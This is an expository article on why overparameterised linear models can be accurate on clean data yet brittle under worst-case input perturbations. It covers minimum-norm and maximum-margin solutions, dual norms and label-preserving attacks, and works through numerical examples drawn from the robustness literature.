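# Why overparameterised linear models can be accurate on clean data and brittle under adversarial perturbations

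## Linear classifiers, excess parameters and worst-case perturbations

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each number in the input by a weight, adding the products and taking the sign of the total. Researchers have returned to this old statistical tool because it reproduces two odd facts about large neural networks. Such networks often predict well on new data despite having far more adjustable weights than training examples, which older statistical advice says should ruin their predictions. They can also change their answer when someone alters an input by an amount too small for a person to notice. Both facts can hold at once in a linear model, which is simple enough that one can work out why by hand.

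Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, describe two bodies of research that seem to disagree. Some researchers argue that high dimension makes models vulnerable to small, well-chosen perturbations, while others find that adding features past the point of exact fit can improve predictions. In one of Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, the error on new data kept falling as they added features, while the model grew more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another.

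An input x is a list of d numbers, called features, and a linear classifier has a list w of d weights, one for each feature. Its score for x is ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the label it predicts is the sign of the score, +1 or −1. A training procedure picks w using the training data, which are n inputs with known labels. Test data are new inputs from the same source, and clean accuracy is the share of them that the model labels correctly.

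### Many exact fits, and which one training finds

Fitting every training label exactly (interpolation) means solving n equations, ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ, in d unknowns. When d exceeds n, the model is overparameterised, and if the training inputs are linearly independent, there are infinitely many solutions. Two solutions can differ by any vector orthogonal to all the training inputs, because adding such a vector changes no training score. A new input usually has some component orthogonal to the training inputs, so two exact fits can give different predictions for it. Getting only the signs right is easier still. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that infinitely many directions then separate the training data, but only some of them predict well on new data.

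Suppose a linear model has three weights and one training example, the input (2, 1, −2) with label +1, and the true label is the sign of the first feature. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) fit the example exactly and match the true rule up to scale. The weights (0, 1, 0) ignore the only feature that matters, but they also fit the example exactly, so the data provide no basis for choosing between the two.

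The fitting procedure therefore determines which exact fit is chosen. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length ‖w‖₂. In the example it is (2, 1, −2)/9, which has length 1/3, while the exact fit that uses the true rule has length 1/2. The minimum-norm interpolator puts weight on all three features, including two that carry no information, because spreading the weight reduces the Euclidean length.

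Gradient descent on the squared error finds the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly, when it starts from zero. Each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, which contains only one exact fit, the shortest. Vardi notes that from another starting point, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) ends at the exact fit closest to that point. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₂² to the squared error, approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as λ shrinks to zero.

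For classification, the usual counterpart is the maximum-margin classifier, or hard-margin support vector machine. It is the shortest w for which yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 on every training example. A training point with a score of exactly ±1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so the shortest w puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest points, the "support vectors". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes maximum margin as playing the same role in separable classification as minimum norm plays in regression.

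Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·score)), converges in direction to this classifier even though the loss has no explicit margin term. No finite weights bring the loss to zero on separable data, so the weights keep growing, roughly as log t after t steps, and only their direction converges. Points with large scores soon contribute exponentially little to the gradient, so the points closest to the boundary determine its direction. The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks much more slowly, like 1/log t, so a model may still be some way from the maximum margin at the end of an ordinary training run. Soudry and colleagues also warn that the result is specific to gradient descent and that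 an adaptive method such as Adam changes it. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains that logistic regression with a ridge penalty also converges to this classifier as the penalty goes to zero.

The maximum-margin and minimum-norm solutions are sometimes the same vector. If every training point is a support vector, all the inequalities yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 hold as equalities, and the maximum-margin problem becomes the minimum-norm problem. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, show that the solutions coincide exactly when every βᵢ has the same sign as its label yᵢ, where β = K⁻¹y and K is the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. This is more likely in high dimensions because independent random inputs become nearly orthogonal, which makes K close to a multiple of the identity matrix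 and β close to a multiple of y.

For independent features of equal variance, Hsu and colleagues showed that support vector machines and linear regression coincide when the number of features, d, is well above n log n, where n is the number of training examples. In *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) found that the transition for Gaussian features occurs at d = 2n log n, or about 13,800 features for 1,000 training examples. In their simulations with six different feature distributions, it occurred at the same point. If d grows only in proportion to n, the probability of exact coincidence, which requires every training point to be a support vector, goes to zero. Even then, nearly all the points can be support vectors. A formula by Buhot and Gordon, which Hsu and colleagues quote for Gaussian data, implies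 that roughly 99.5% of them are at d = 8n.

All of this assumes that the features are equally scaled. Hsu and colleagues also give an example with 32 training points and 32,769 sine and cosine features, where all 32 points are support vectors under one choice of feature scales but only 18 are under another. An effective dimension, defined as the total variance of the features divided by the largest single variance, is a better guide than the number of features. Its analogue in this example is about 21.6 for the first choice of scales and 2.2 for the second.

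### How far a perturbation can move the score

Now let an adversary add a perturbation δ to the input. The new score is ⟨w, x⟩ + ⟨w, δ⟩, so the shift depends on the weights and the perturbation but not on the input. A norm limits the adversary's budget ε. An l2 attack limits the Euclidean length of δ, and an l-infinity attack limits the largest change to any single feature. In general, for an l_p attack, Hölder's inequality gives

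|⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the norm that bounds the attack. For l2 attacks it is also l2, and the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For l-infinity attacks it is l1, the sum of the absolute weights, and the inequality follows from |Σ wⱼδⱼ| ≤ Σ |wⱼ||δⱼ| ≤ ε Σ |wⱼ|.

An adversary who knows the weights can always reach the bound. Under l2, δ = εw/‖w‖₂ shifts the score by exactly ε‖w‖₂. Under l-infinity, moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. Under l1, the adversary puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest absolute weight. For the norms in between, Ribeiro and Schön make δⱼ proportional to sign(wⱼ)|wⱼ|^(q/p), then scale δ to size ε. In regression, which is their focus, the worst-case absolute error therefore equals the ordinary absolute error plus ε‖w‖_q.

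The choice of norm matters greatly when there are many small weights. For example, a thousand weights of 0.01 have an l2 norm of about 0.32 but an l1 norm of 10.

An adversary can flip a linear classifier's answer when it can shift the score ⟨w, x⟩ by at least the score's own size. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, write this condition as ε‖w‖_q ≥ |⟨w, x⟩|, counting an input that lands exactly on the boundary as flipped. Equivalently, ε must be at least |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖_q, the input's distance to the boundary in the norm that limits the attack. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change this distance, because the score and the norm grow by the same factor. In regression, the labels fix the scale, and a large norm is harmful on its own.

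Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly after the worst perturbation of size ε. These are the inputs with y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖_q. When ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Some perturbations ought to change the answer, because they change what the input is. If the true label is the sign of ⟨w*, x⟩, one way to exclude those cases is to allow only perturbations with ⟨w*, δ⟩ = 0, which leave the true score where it was. These are label-preserving attacks. Split the fitted weights into a part along w* and a part w⊥ orthogonal to it. The part along w* adds nothing to ⟨w, δ⟩, so under l2 the largest possible shift is ε‖w⊥‖₂, and a perturbation along w⊥ reaches it. (For other norms the formula is less tidy.)

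In the three-weight example, multiplying the minimum-norm weights by 9 clears the fraction and gives (2, 1, −2), without changing any predicted label. The test input x = (1, 0.5, 0.5) has true label +1, and its fitted score is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the model classifies it correctly. The rescaled weights have an l2 norm of 3 and an l1 norm of 5. Their component orthogonal to the true rule is (0, 1, −2), which has length √5.

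| Attack | Norm that counts | Smallest ε that flips the fitted rule | Perturbation | Smallest ε that flips the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 3 | 0.50 | (−0.33, −0.17, 0.33) | 1 |
| l-infinity | 5 | 0.30 | (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3) | 1 |
| l2, label-preserving | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.67 | (0, −0.3, 0.6) | none |

In the l-infinity row, the perturbed input is (0.7, 0.2, 0.8), and its score is 1.4 + 0.2 − 1.6 = 0. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction makes the fitted rule output −1, even though the first feature, which alone determines the true label, is still well above zero.

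### Random noise is much weaker

A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score far less. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the shift in the score has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√d. The worst-case shift, ε‖w‖₂, is √d times this standard deviation, which is a factor of about 1.7 in three dimensions and 50 in 2,500.

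Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times longer than the worst-case perturbation to change a linear classifier's label, up to constants and with high probability. If an adversary can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of dimension m, the factor falls to √(d/m). An adversary restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times longer than the unrestricted worst case.

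A numerical example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a ratio of at least 15 at d = 2,500. The example uses the noise level at which 1% of random perturbations succeed. A one-in-a-hundred draw lies about 2.3 standard deviations out, so the expected ratio is 50/2.3, or roughly 21, rather than 50. This is consistent with the reported bound.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the gap between random and worst-case noise depends on how the weight is spread across features, not on high dimension alone. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) found that the ratio is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. With randomly drawn weights, this is again of order √d. With a single nonzero weight, it is 1 however large d is, because only one feature matters and random noise on that feature is about as harmful as chosen noise.

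### "Brittle" compared with what?

Low robust accuracy may be due more to the task than to the model. In the 2015 example, no linear rule that classifies the data perfectly can have an l2 robustness above 0.1, and the best such rule reaches that limit, so overfitting is a poor explanation for it. The sensible baseline is the robust accuracy of the true rule under the same attack.

If the input features are independent standard Gaussians, a linear classifier's score divided by ‖w‖₂ follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the weights. An l2 attack with ε = 0.5 can flip the prediction for every input whose standardised score lies within 0.5 of zero, which is 38% of inputs. Even a model that matches the true rule exactly therefore has a robust accuracy of only 62%, and this is the baseline for judging other models.

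How brittle a rule is can depend on which norm limits the attack. Let d = 10,000, let the true rule use only the first feature, and let a fitted rule have weight 0.95 on that feature and weights of size 0.00312 on each of the other 9,999. The fitted rule's clean accuracy is about 90%, and its robust accuracy under the l2 attack is about 61%, a point below the baseline. Under an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.05, the true rule's robust accuracy is 96%. The fitted rule's l1 norm is about 32, so the same attack can shift its score by 1.6 standard deviations, and at most 11% of inputs are still classified correctly.

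Label-preserving attacks simplify the comparison because they cannot change the true score, so the true rule's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every ε. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) use such perturbations for this purpose in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. When the labels are noiseless, any loss they measure comes from the fitted rule.

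### Raw inputs and fixed features

So far, the features have been the input itself. Many models called linear first pass the input through a fixed nonlinear map φ and then compute the score ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. They are linear in the weights, so the earlier account of exact fits, minimum norm and maximum margin still applies with φ(x) in place of x, and d is the number of features φ produces. Kaushik, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs*, extended the conditions under which the minimum-norm and maximum-margin solutions coincide to such models, including those with Fourier features.

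The attack does not carry over so easily to a model that is linear in features φ(x), because an adversary changes x and cannot set the features one by one. In the sine-and-cosine example of Hsu and colleagues, the input is a single number, so the adversary can only increase or decrease it, which changes all 32,769 features together. The shift in the score is ⟨w, φ(x + δ) − φ(x)⟩, which depends on x. For very small ε, the largest shift is roughly ε times the dual norm of the score's gradient with respect to x, so the gradient plays the role that w plays for raw inputs. For larger ε, the curvature of φ matters as well. A feature such as cos(kt) changes up to k times as fast as t does, so a small change in the input can change the score sharply even when the weights are small.

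## One informative feature and many faint ones, worked in numbers

When the features are the raw input, a model with a single useful feature can have high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy. The numbers below come from formulas derived in this section, not from a published experiment. Readers can check most of them with a calculator and a normal distribution table.

The first feature, x₁, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label y is its sign. There are also N faint features, which are independent of each other and of x₁, and therefore of the label. Each is Gaussian with mean 0 and a small variance s, so their total variance is T = Ns. The training set has n examples, all correctly labelled. In the main case, n = 1,000, N = 100,000 and s = 0.001, so T = 100. Each faint feature then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and there are roughly 100 features per training example.

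### Why the faint features get any weight

Let w₁ be the fitted weight on x₁, g the list of faint features and b the list of weights on them. An exact fit requires w₁x₁ + ⟨b, g⟩ = y on every training example. The informative feature can't achieve this alone, because w₁x₁ varies continuously while y is always +1 or −1. The fitted value of w₁ is 0.725, so the informative feature contributes 0.07 to the score of an example with x₁ = 0.1 and 1.45 to the score of an example with x₁ = 2. Both examples have the label +1, so the faint features have to add 0.93 to the first score and subtract 0.45 from the second.

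These leftovers, r = y − w₁x₁, are the residuals. Every label is correct, but a linear model has to fit the residuals much as it would fit noise. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, call this "misspecification noise" and point out that it is correlated with the features, unlike random label errors.

The faint features can absorb any set of residuals because N is much larger than n. The faint part of one training input has a squared length of about T = 100, while the inner product between the faint parts of two different inputs is typically about 0.3. The faint parts are therefore nearly orthogonal, and each training example has a direction almost to itself, along which the fit can correct its score without disturbing the others. Correcting a score by r along a direction of length √T takes a weight vector of squared length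 r²/T. Adding up over n examples gives

‖b‖² ≈ nv/T,

where v is the average squared residual. Since y·x₁ = |x₁|, and |x₁| has mean c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798,

v = 1 − 2c·w₁ + w₁².

The minimum-norm interpolator makes w₁² + ‖b‖² as small as possible, that is, w₁² + (n/T)(1 − 2c·w₁ + w₁²). Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives

w₁ = c·n/(n + T).

In the main case w₁ = 0.798 × 1,000/1,100 ≈ 0.725 and v ≈ 0.369. The squared tail norm ‖b‖² is about 3.69, so the tail norm is about 1.92. The typical faint weight is only 0.006, but the norm of all the faint weights together is more than two and a half times w₁, the weight on the informative feature.

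The derivation makes two approximations. It treats the matrix of inner products between the faint parts as exactly T times the identity, and it replaces sums over the training set with their expected values. *Task Shift* (LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar, 2025) gives sharper bounds that support the first approximation. In that analysis, w₁ is close to c·τ/(1 + τ), where τ is the trace of the matrix's inverse, and the relative error shrinks as n grows. If the matrix is T times the identity, τ = n/T and the formula above follows. For independent Gaussian features, the exact mean of τ is n/(s(N − n − 1)), which is about 1% larger than n/T in the main case. The second approximation matters slightly more, because w₁ varies by about 2% from one training set of 1,000 to another. The accuracies below could move by about a percentage point.

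### High clean accuracy, low robust accuracy

On a new input the score is w₁x₁ + ⟨b, g⟩. The second term is noise with standard deviation √s·‖b‖ ≈ 0.061, compared with 0.725 for the first term. The noise flips the sign only when x₁ is close to zero, so clean accuracy is about 97%.

An l2 attack of size 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5 × ‖w‖₂ ≈ 1.03. An input can withstand this attack only if |x₁| is above roughly 1.4, which is true of about 16% of inputs, compared with 62% under the true rule. If the attack must preserve the label, the adversary changes only the faint features. The largest shift is then 0.5 × 1.92 = 0.96, and robust accuracy is about 19%, while the true rule keeps 100%. Vilucchio and colleagues give a general formula for the share of Gaussian inputs vulnerable to a label-preserving l2 attack, 2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖₂/σ) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function and σ is the standard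 deviation of the score. Here it gives 2Φ(1.32) − 1, or 81%, which matches the result above. Random noise of length 0.5, by contrast, would typically shift the score by 0.003.

If N rises to 1,000,000 and s falls to 0.0001, T stays at 100. The tail norm also stays the same, because it depends on n, v and T, which have not changed. The noise on a clean input falls to 0.019, because the same total weight is now on fainter features. Clean accuracy rises to about 99%, while robust accuracy stays at 16% and 19%.

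If we go the other way and set N = 2,000, with T still 100, the faint parts are no longer nearly orthogonal. Using the exact mean of τ instead of n/T, we get a clean accuracy of about 79% and a label-preserving robust accuracy of about 16%. So in this model, adding parameters at a fixed T greatly improves clean accuracy but hardly affects robustness, and the clean test score alone would not reveal this.

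### Survival, contamination and hidden weight

Muthukumar and colleagues analyse clean error through two quantities. Survival, SU, is the fraction of the true coefficient that remains in the fitted model. Contamination, CN, is the standard deviation of everything the other features add to the score of a new input. In this model, where the true coefficient is 1,

SU = w₁ ≈ 0.725 and CN = √s·‖b‖ ≈ 0.061.

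For Gaussian features and one informative feature, they prove that the clean classification error is exactly

1/2 − (1/π)·arctan(SU/CN).

Classification accuracy depends only on the ratio of survival to contamination, so a model can lose most of its signal and still classify well if contamination falls faster. If the task is instead to predict x₁ itself, the mean squared error is (1 − SU)² + CN², so accurate prediction needs survival near 1 as well as contamination near 0. The factor c = √(2/π) in w₁ keeps survival below 1 even when T is tiny. Muthukumar and colleagues note that the same factor appears in signal processing when a receiver records only the sign of a signal.

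Their main theorem concerns data in which a few features have a higher variance than all the rest. Put into the terms of this model, it distinguishes three ranges as n grows:

- If T is far below n, the minimum-norm interpolator succeeds at both regression and classification.
- If T lies between n and √(nN), classification succeeds but regression fails.
- If T is far above √(nN), both fail.

In the main case, n is 1,000 and √(nN) is 10,000, so T = 100 is in the range where the model performs well on clean data.

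Neither quantity measures robustness, though. Contamination multiplies each squared weight by the variance of its feature, so a weight on a faint feature adds little to it, but the effect of an l2 attack depends on the full weight. The tail norm is CN/√s, which is about 32 times the contamination in the main case and 100 times in the version with a million faint features. The interpolator's weight vector is therefore long in directions where ordinary data vary little, and error on a clean test set barely reflects that length.

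### Brittleness does not rise steadily with the tail variance

It would be natural to guess that less total variance in the faint features means less harm. The formulas give a different answer. Under a label-preserving attack, what counts is the ratio of the tail norm to w₁, because the numerator sets how far the adversary can push and the denominator sets how strongly the true signal resists. Substituting the expressions for v and w₁ and simplifying gives

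(‖b‖/w₁)² = (π/2 − 1)·(n/T) + (π/2)·(T/n) + π − 2.

As T increases, one term shrinks and another grows. In the table, s varies while n = 1,000 and N = 100,000 stay fixed.

| T/n | w₁ | Tail norm | Tail norm / w₁ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, label-preserving l2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 6.03 | 7.6 | 98% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.92 | 2.6 | 97% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 96% | 39% |
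| 10 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 71% | 19% |

At small T, the faint part of each training input is short, so correcting a score by a given amount takes large weights. The residuals don't shrink with T, because a straight line in x₁ misses the ±1 labels by about the same amount however faint the other features are. At large T, small weights on the faint features are enough to fit the labels, so the minimum-norm interpolator uses them instead of x₁, and the signal fades faster than the tail norm. The ratio of tail norm to signal is lowest at T/n = √(1 − 2/π), which is about 0.6.

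The top row has the best clean accuracy in the table and almost no robustness at all.

Wang, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting*, study a closely related model and also separate the variance of each noise feature from the total. Their classifier has a fixed number of features and a growing amount of data, and it minimises a ramp loss, which is flat for examples well on the right or wrong side of the boundary. The fitted rule puts some weight on the noise features, although the best possible rule in their setting puts none there. This weight goes to zero as the variance of the noise features goes to zero, which is the opposite of the top row of the table. The results differ because nothing in their setting forces the model to fit every label exactly.

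### Changing the labels or the fitting rule

If exact fitting of ±1 labels is the problem, changing the labels or relaxing the exact fit should help. Suppose first that the training targets are the values of x₁ instead of their signs. The minimum-norm interpolator then has w₁ = n/(n + T) ≈ 0.91 and a tail norm of about 0.29. With the same inputs and fitting rule, robust accuracy under the label-preserving attack rises from 19% to 87%. This result fits a remark in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024), a paper about noisy labels, which a model can sometimes fit exactly with little harm to its average error. Hao and Zhang observe that with noiseless real-valued labels the interpolator is a projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, so it can't be longer than the true weights, and they conclude that it is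 robust. Their argument no longer applies when the targets are rounded to ±1, even though every label is still correct.

The maximum-margin classifier keeps the ±1 labels but does not require scores to match them exactly, so a score of 1.45 can stay at 1.45. In this model it differs from the minimum-norm interpolator. The sign test for whether the two solutions coincide fails on every training point with |x₁| above 1/w₁ ≈ 1.38, which is about 17% of points. The effective dimension is only 101, even though the model has 100,001 features, far above the threshold of about 13,800 that applies when features are equally scaled.

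The same near-orthogonality argument approximates the maximum-margin weights. The faint features now have to make up only the shortfalls below a margin of 1, so we minimise w₁² + (n/T) times the average of max(0, 1 − w₁|x₁|)². A numerical solution for the main case gives w₁ ≈ 1.05 and a tail norm of about 1.56. Clean accuracy is between 98% and 99%, and label-preserving robust accuracy is about 46%. In their simulations, Muthukumar and colleagues found that the two classifiers had remarkably similar clean errors. The clean errors are also similar here, but the robust accuracies differ by a factor of more than two.

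The gap widens as T falls. At T/n = 0.01 the maximum-margin classifier still has a robust accuracy of about 48%, compared with almost 0% for the interpolator and 100% for the true rule. The maximum-margin classifier's ratio of tail norm to w₁ tends to √2 as T/n goes to zero. The collapse at the top of the table therefore comes from fitting ±1 exactly under squared error, not from separating the classes with the shortest possible weights.

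A ridge penalty weakens the exact fit directly. With a penalty of strength λ on the summed squared error, the formulas become

w₁ = c·n/(n + T + λ) and ‖b‖² = nvT/(T + λ)².

With λ = 900 in the main case, w₁ falls to 0.40, but the tail norm falls much further, from 1.92 to 0.23. Clean accuracy is about 99%, and robust accuracy under the label-preserving attack is about 77%. Under the unrestricted l2 attack it is about 56%, not far below the true rule's 62%. The penalised model gives up on about 90% of each residual, yet it still puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary. In this model, then, the penalty improves robustness and clean accuracy together. (Donhauser and colleagues prove a robustness benefit of ridge regression for noiseless Gaussian data without faint features.)

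Increasing the penalty further continues to help here. In the limit, the weights point along the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and robust accuracy under the label-preserving attack reaches about 84%. Wang and colleagues use this average as their point of comparison. In one of their benchmarks, the variance of the weights on noise features is nearly thirty times higher under ramp fitting than under the simple average, partly because ramp fitting uses only the examples that fall on the sloping section of the loss. The average does well here partly because one informative feature has a far larger variance than any of the others, so this result does not support averaging in general.

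An even simpler repair here is to delete every weight except the largest, which recovers the true rule because the informative feature has weight 0.725 and the largest of the 100,000 faint weights is about 0.03. LaBonte and colleagues prove a more general result. When only a few features carry signal, the largest entries of the minimum-norm classifier identify them, even when the classifier itself predicts badly. They use this to turn a classifier into a regression model with a little extra data, not to defend the classifier against perturbations. Their proof requires the informative directions to line up with individual features. If someone rotated the inputs so that the signal was spread over all 100,001 coordinates, the minimum-norm interpolator would rotate with them and be exactly as brittle, but its largest weights would no longer identify the signal.

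### Does the attacker have too much power?

In *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021) object to overparameterised models on raw inputs because the adversary can move in more dimensions than there are training examples, "making the adversary unreasonably powerful". In this model, the adversary pushes the input in a direction where real data hardly vary. Is the brittleness then just a product of an unnatural attack?

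A perturbation of length 0.5 spread over 100,000 faint features changes each one by only about 0.0016 (root mean square), which is 5% of its standard deviation. The attack does not need larger changes to a few features. Even if no faint feature may move by more than 5% of its standard deviation, the adversary can shift the score by about 0.77, because the faint weights have an l1 norm of about 480. Robust accuracy is then about 29%.

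The overall size of the input does not reveal the attack either, because the squared length of the faint part is about 100 and varies by about 0.45 from one input to the next, while the attack typically adds 0.25.

Along b, however, ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the attack moves the input by about 16 standard deviations, far more than would occur by chance. A defender who knew b could detect the attack by projecting each input onto b, and could also remove the component along b from the weights.

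So the objection has force, but how much depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. If the budget were 0.5 standard deviations of the data in whatever direction the adversary chose, rather than 0.5 in raw units, the largest label-preserving shift would be half the contamination, or 0.03. Robust accuracy would then be about 95%, two points below clean accuracy. For an adversary limited in that way, contamination is the right measure of the danger, and the fitted rule is nearly safe. The plain l2 norm makes sense if the limit doesn't depend on how the data vary, for example if it represents changes that a sensor or a human observer would fail to notice. Under that limit, 81% of inputs remain open to attack.

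## Many weak features that are all informative

In the model with faint features, an accurate rule could ignore those features because they were uninformative about the label. When every feature is slightly informative, ignoring features is harder because accuracy depends on many small weights. An adversary can exploit all of these weights.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a linear score in high dimension is enough to produce adversarial examples, which became known as the linear explanation. Earlier explanations had blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If d weights have an average absolute size a, their l1 norm is ad, so an l-infinity attack of fixed size ε can shift the score by εad, which grows with d. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard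 set of digit images, and its error was 1.6%. An attack with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the clean score also grows with d, so the ratio between the shift and the score need not change. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, both about 0.16 per pixel.

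The objection is correct for enlarged images, because interpolated pixels repeat the signal without weakening it in any one pixel. But extra features can also let a classifier succeed with far less signal in each. Suppose each of d features has mean ηy, where y = ±1 is the label, plus independent noise of variance 1. Their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so predicting the label from the sign of the average gives 99.9% accuracy when η = 3/√d. That is 0.3 per feature at d = 100 and 0.003 at d = 1,000,000. An adversary only has to overcome the signal in each feature, so the change it needs to make to each one shrinks at the same rate.

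### When high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their data have d weak features of the kind just described and one strong feature, x₁, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label 51% of the time and x₁ 95% of the time, but the average of the weak features predicts it 99.9% of the time.

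Now let an l-infinity adversary change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, or 6% of the noise in a weak feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − e then has a robust accuracy of at most

e·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the bound is 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

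The proof considers a single attack, in which the adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. Their means change from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly like the weak features of the opposite class. On clean data, x₁ and the weak features point to different labels only when x₁ is wrong, which is 5% of the time. A classifier that makes errors on 1% of inputs can get at most a fifth of these conflicts wrong, so it must side with the weak features in at least 80% of them. Under attack the weak features point the wrong way, and they conflict with x₁ on 95% of inputs. These conflicts have the same distribution as the clean ones, so the classifier still sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time. It is then right on at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% of inputs. (The full proof also covers the 5% of attacked inputs on which x₁ and the weak features are both misleading, and they do not raise the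 bound.)

The theorem covers nonlinear classifiers and has no training set in it, so neither overfitting nor excess parameters can be the cause. The best possible classifier for these data happens to be linear. Bayes' rule gives it the score

x₁·ln(p/(1 − p)) + 2η·(sum of the weak features).

With the numbers above, the first term is ±2.9, while the second has a mean of 18 in the direction of the true label and a standard deviation of 6. Clean accuracy is about 99.95%. The attack reverses the sign of the second term's mean, so robust accuracy is below 1%.

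Averaging the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, worked well against faint features but fails here. With unlimited data, the average puts weight 0.9 on x₁ and 0.03 on each weak feature. Together, the weak features contribute 9 to a typical score, compared with 0.9 from x₁, and robust accuracy is again below 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ the robust feature, but whether it is robust depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. An l2 adversary needs a perturbation of length 1 to bring x₁ to zero, but typically needs one of length 3 to bring the average of the weak features to zero. Under an l2 attack of length 1, the rule that uses only x₁ fails on every input, while the rule that averages the weak features keeps about 98% robust accuracy.

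### The same conflict in regression

Ribeiro and Schön adapted the construction to regression, where the arithmetic is simpler. The target y is Gaussian with variance 1. Given y, each of the d features has mean y/√d and variance 1/d, and the predictor gives every feature the weight 1/√d. The signal adds up to d × (1/√d) × (y/√d) = y, so the only error comes from the remaining noise, and the mean squared error is 1/d. These weights are close to the exact least-squares optimum, which multiplies them by d/(d + 1).

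The l2 norm of the weights is 1 at every d, but their l1 norm is √d. At d = 10,000 the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the l1 norm is 100, so a change of 0.01 in every feature shifts the prediction by 1.

No other choice of weights avoids this. The weights must sum to √d for the prediction to rise by 1 when y does, so their l1 norm is at least √d. Nonlinear predictors do not help either, because the mean of every feature falls by 0.01 when y falls by 1. The adversary can therefore produce an input typical of a different target by subtracting 0.01 from each feature.

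Ribeiro and Schön measure the average damage by the adversarial risk, the mean squared error under attack, which is the average of (|error| + ε‖w‖_q)². Since (a + b)² lies between a² + b² and 2(a² + b²) for non-negative a and b,

R + ε²‖w‖_q² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2(R + ε²‖w‖_q²),

where R is the clean risk. In the example with ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 1.0001 and the exact value is about 1.016. A model that always answered zero would have a risk of 1, so under this attack the nearly optimal predictor is slightly worse than one that ignores its input.

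When the clean risk is small, the bound implies that the adversarial risk can grow without limit only if ε‖w‖_q does. One can therefore study how additional features affect the adversarial risk by tracking the clean risk and ‖w‖_q.

### More features can help under l2 and hurt under l-infinity

Ribeiro and Schön apply this to the minimum-norm interpolator, first with isotropic features, meaning uncorrelated features of equal variance. The target is a fixed linear function of the features plus noise. When d exceeds n and both are large, the squared l2 norm of the fitted weights is approximately

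r²·(n/d) + σ²/(d/n − 1),

where r is the length of the true weights and σ² is the noise variance. Both the norm and the clean risk peak sharply near d = n, where the fit has barely enough freedom to match the noise, and fall again beyond it. This second fall is called double descent, and the l2 adversarial risk inherits it.

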